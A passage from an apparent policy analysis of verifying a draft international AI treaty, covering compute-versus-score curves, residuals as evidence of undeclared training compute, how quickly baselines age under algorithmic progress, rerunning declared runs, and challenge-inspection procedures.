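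Borrowing cannot help with methods that developers keep secret. Under most rules, a developer with a secret method four times as efficient as the public ones would appear anomalous without having broken any rule. The draft treaty is unusual because it also restricts research. A run in the monitored band may use only approved techniques, so a large residual there could mean a hidden run or a forbidden method, and both would be violations. Scher and colleagues say that finding a new method in a monitored run would be evidence of restricted research. This removes much of the ambiguity in a residual, but there could still be a legal explanation, since distillation, for instance, may be on the approved list. Below 10²² FLOP the list doesn't apply, so a developer may use an unlisted technique there without breaking that rule, although the draft's separate limits on research still apply.

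### Anchors below the frontier

Reference runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP provide little evidence about models a hundred or a thousand times larger. Mertens and colleagues' slope fell from 1.10 logits per tenfold increase in compute for smaller models to 0.47 for larger ones. Suppose the slope really changed like that at 10²⁴ FLOP. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would then score 3 × 0.47 = 1.41 logits higher than one trained with 10²⁴. On a curve extended from the reference runs at the steeper slope, that gain corresponds to only 10^(1.41 ÷ 1.10), or about 19, times the compute. The developer could declare 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fiftieth of the true figure, and the model would have a residual of zero.

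Errors in the public compute figures may exaggerate the change in slope, but anchors in the monitored band can't settle the question.

The draft would allow the treaty body to authorise larger runs for activities it considers safe, but a reference run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million and create the kind of model the treaty is meant to prevent. Existing models are a better source of high anchors. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Their developers could open the training logs to auditors as a condition of joining. The treaty body should treat those logs as declarations until hardware or financial records confirm them, because a low figure for an old model would raise the curve and make later understatements harder to detect.

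### How fast the curve ages

The faster algorithms improve, the more often the treaty body must update its baseline. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, but their estimate for the models that got the most out of their compute is about ninefold, with a range from threefold to fortyfold. This higher estimate is the better guide for a verifier, because the honestly declared models most likely to cause false alarms come from the most efficient developers. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold.

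The table shows the factor by which an honest developer would seem to have understated its compute, for each rate at which its methods might have improved since the treaty body last updated the curve.

| Age of the baseline | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 years | 9 | 36 | 81 |

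New reference runs every three months would keep the error below a factor of two at all three rates, and below about 2.5 even at a fortyfold rate. For one recipe, the runs would cost about $4 million a year in chip time. But progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, and a step like that between two updates would make its first users look as if they had broken the treaty.

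If the treaty's limits on research worked, the curve would go out of date more slowly, and the supervised runs would show by how much. When models in the monitored band begin to beat the anchors, inspectors can look for the reason in the submitted code. A purely statistical alarm would be less reliable. Ho and colleagues built one for sudden accelerations in AI capabilities, and in simulations it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration, so they recommend using it only to pick out cases for further investigation.

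### Spreading what the treaty restricts

Good reference runs require good methods, and the draft treaty is partly meant to stop such methods from spreading. Article VIII would forbid countries to share, teach or publish prohibited research. Yet Article X would oblige the treaty body to give the United States and China everything relevant to compliance, unfiltered. On a plain reading, that includes the recipes for its reference runs and the reports on other countries' monitored runs. Article XIII would keep countries from obtaining models they had not trained, but anyone with the recipe and enough chips could train the model themselves.

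The treaty body could avoid the problem by using only public recipes, but its curve would then lag behind current methods. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the curve's rough slope from a full series of runs with public recipes, and its height from a few observed runs with current ones. The current recipes would stay at the developers' sites, where the draft bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices, and the treaty body would publish only the compute and the score. The compromise assumes that public and current recipes have similar slopes, which is doubtful, since even successive generations of Llama models had different slopes.

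### From a residual to a finding

A residual's value as evidence depends mainly on the scatter around the curve. On public leaderboard data, a residual equivalent to a tenfold understatement was only 3.5 times as likely for a developer that had understated its compute by that much as for an honest one. If audited anchors and equal practice cut the standard deviation from 0.63 to 0.3, the ratio rises to about 260. Where one model in a hundred has such an understatement, this change raises the probability that a flagged developer understated its compute from 3% to 72%.

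That is strong enough to justify an inspection but not a verdict. The calculation assumes normally distributed residuals, but rare honest breakthroughs would make large residuals more common than a normal distribution predicts. It also treats every explanation other than hidden compute as ordinary scatter.

The treaty body should publish a range of compute for each suspect model. In the registry, a score of 60 corresponds to 10²⁵ FLOP. With a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, the 95% range runs from 2.6 × 10²⁴ to 3.9 × 10²⁵, all above the draft treaty's limit. But if the baseline is six months old and methods have improved ninefold a year, the lower end falls to 0.9 × 10²⁴, which is below the limit.

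Inspectors can settle many of these cases by repeating the declared run. They would have the developer's code and data, and a full repetition at the draft's limit would cost about $700,000. Random differences between chips would keep the new weights from matching exactly, but the scores should be close. If the repeated run scores 50 and the suspect model scores 60, something other than the declared training produced the difference. The developer can name a missing ingredient, such as a teacher model, and inspectors can repeat the run with it. If nothing the developer names closes the gap, the declaration is false or incomplete. That finding no longer depends on the curve. At a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same test would cost $70 million, so it could hardly be routine.

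The draft's procedures could accommodate this sequence. A country that receives a query must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. "Credible information" can then lead to a challenge inspection, and a large residual from a recent baseline, confirmed by a second round of tests, could reasonably count as credible information. Each country must accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. If a country's developers honestly declared 300 models in a year, a cutoff that flags 5.6% of them would produce about 17 false alarms, nearly enough to use up that allowance, while one that flags 0.6% would produce about two.

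It should not count as the "credible evidence" that the draft requires for "protective actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. For those, the treaty body would need physical or documentary evidence, such as a failed attempt to repeat the declared run, unexplained chip-hours or an insider's testimony.

A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a treaty can make refusal to cooperate itself a violation. A government that left a large residual unexplained and turned inspectors away would then be in breach even if nobody learned how much compute the model had taken.
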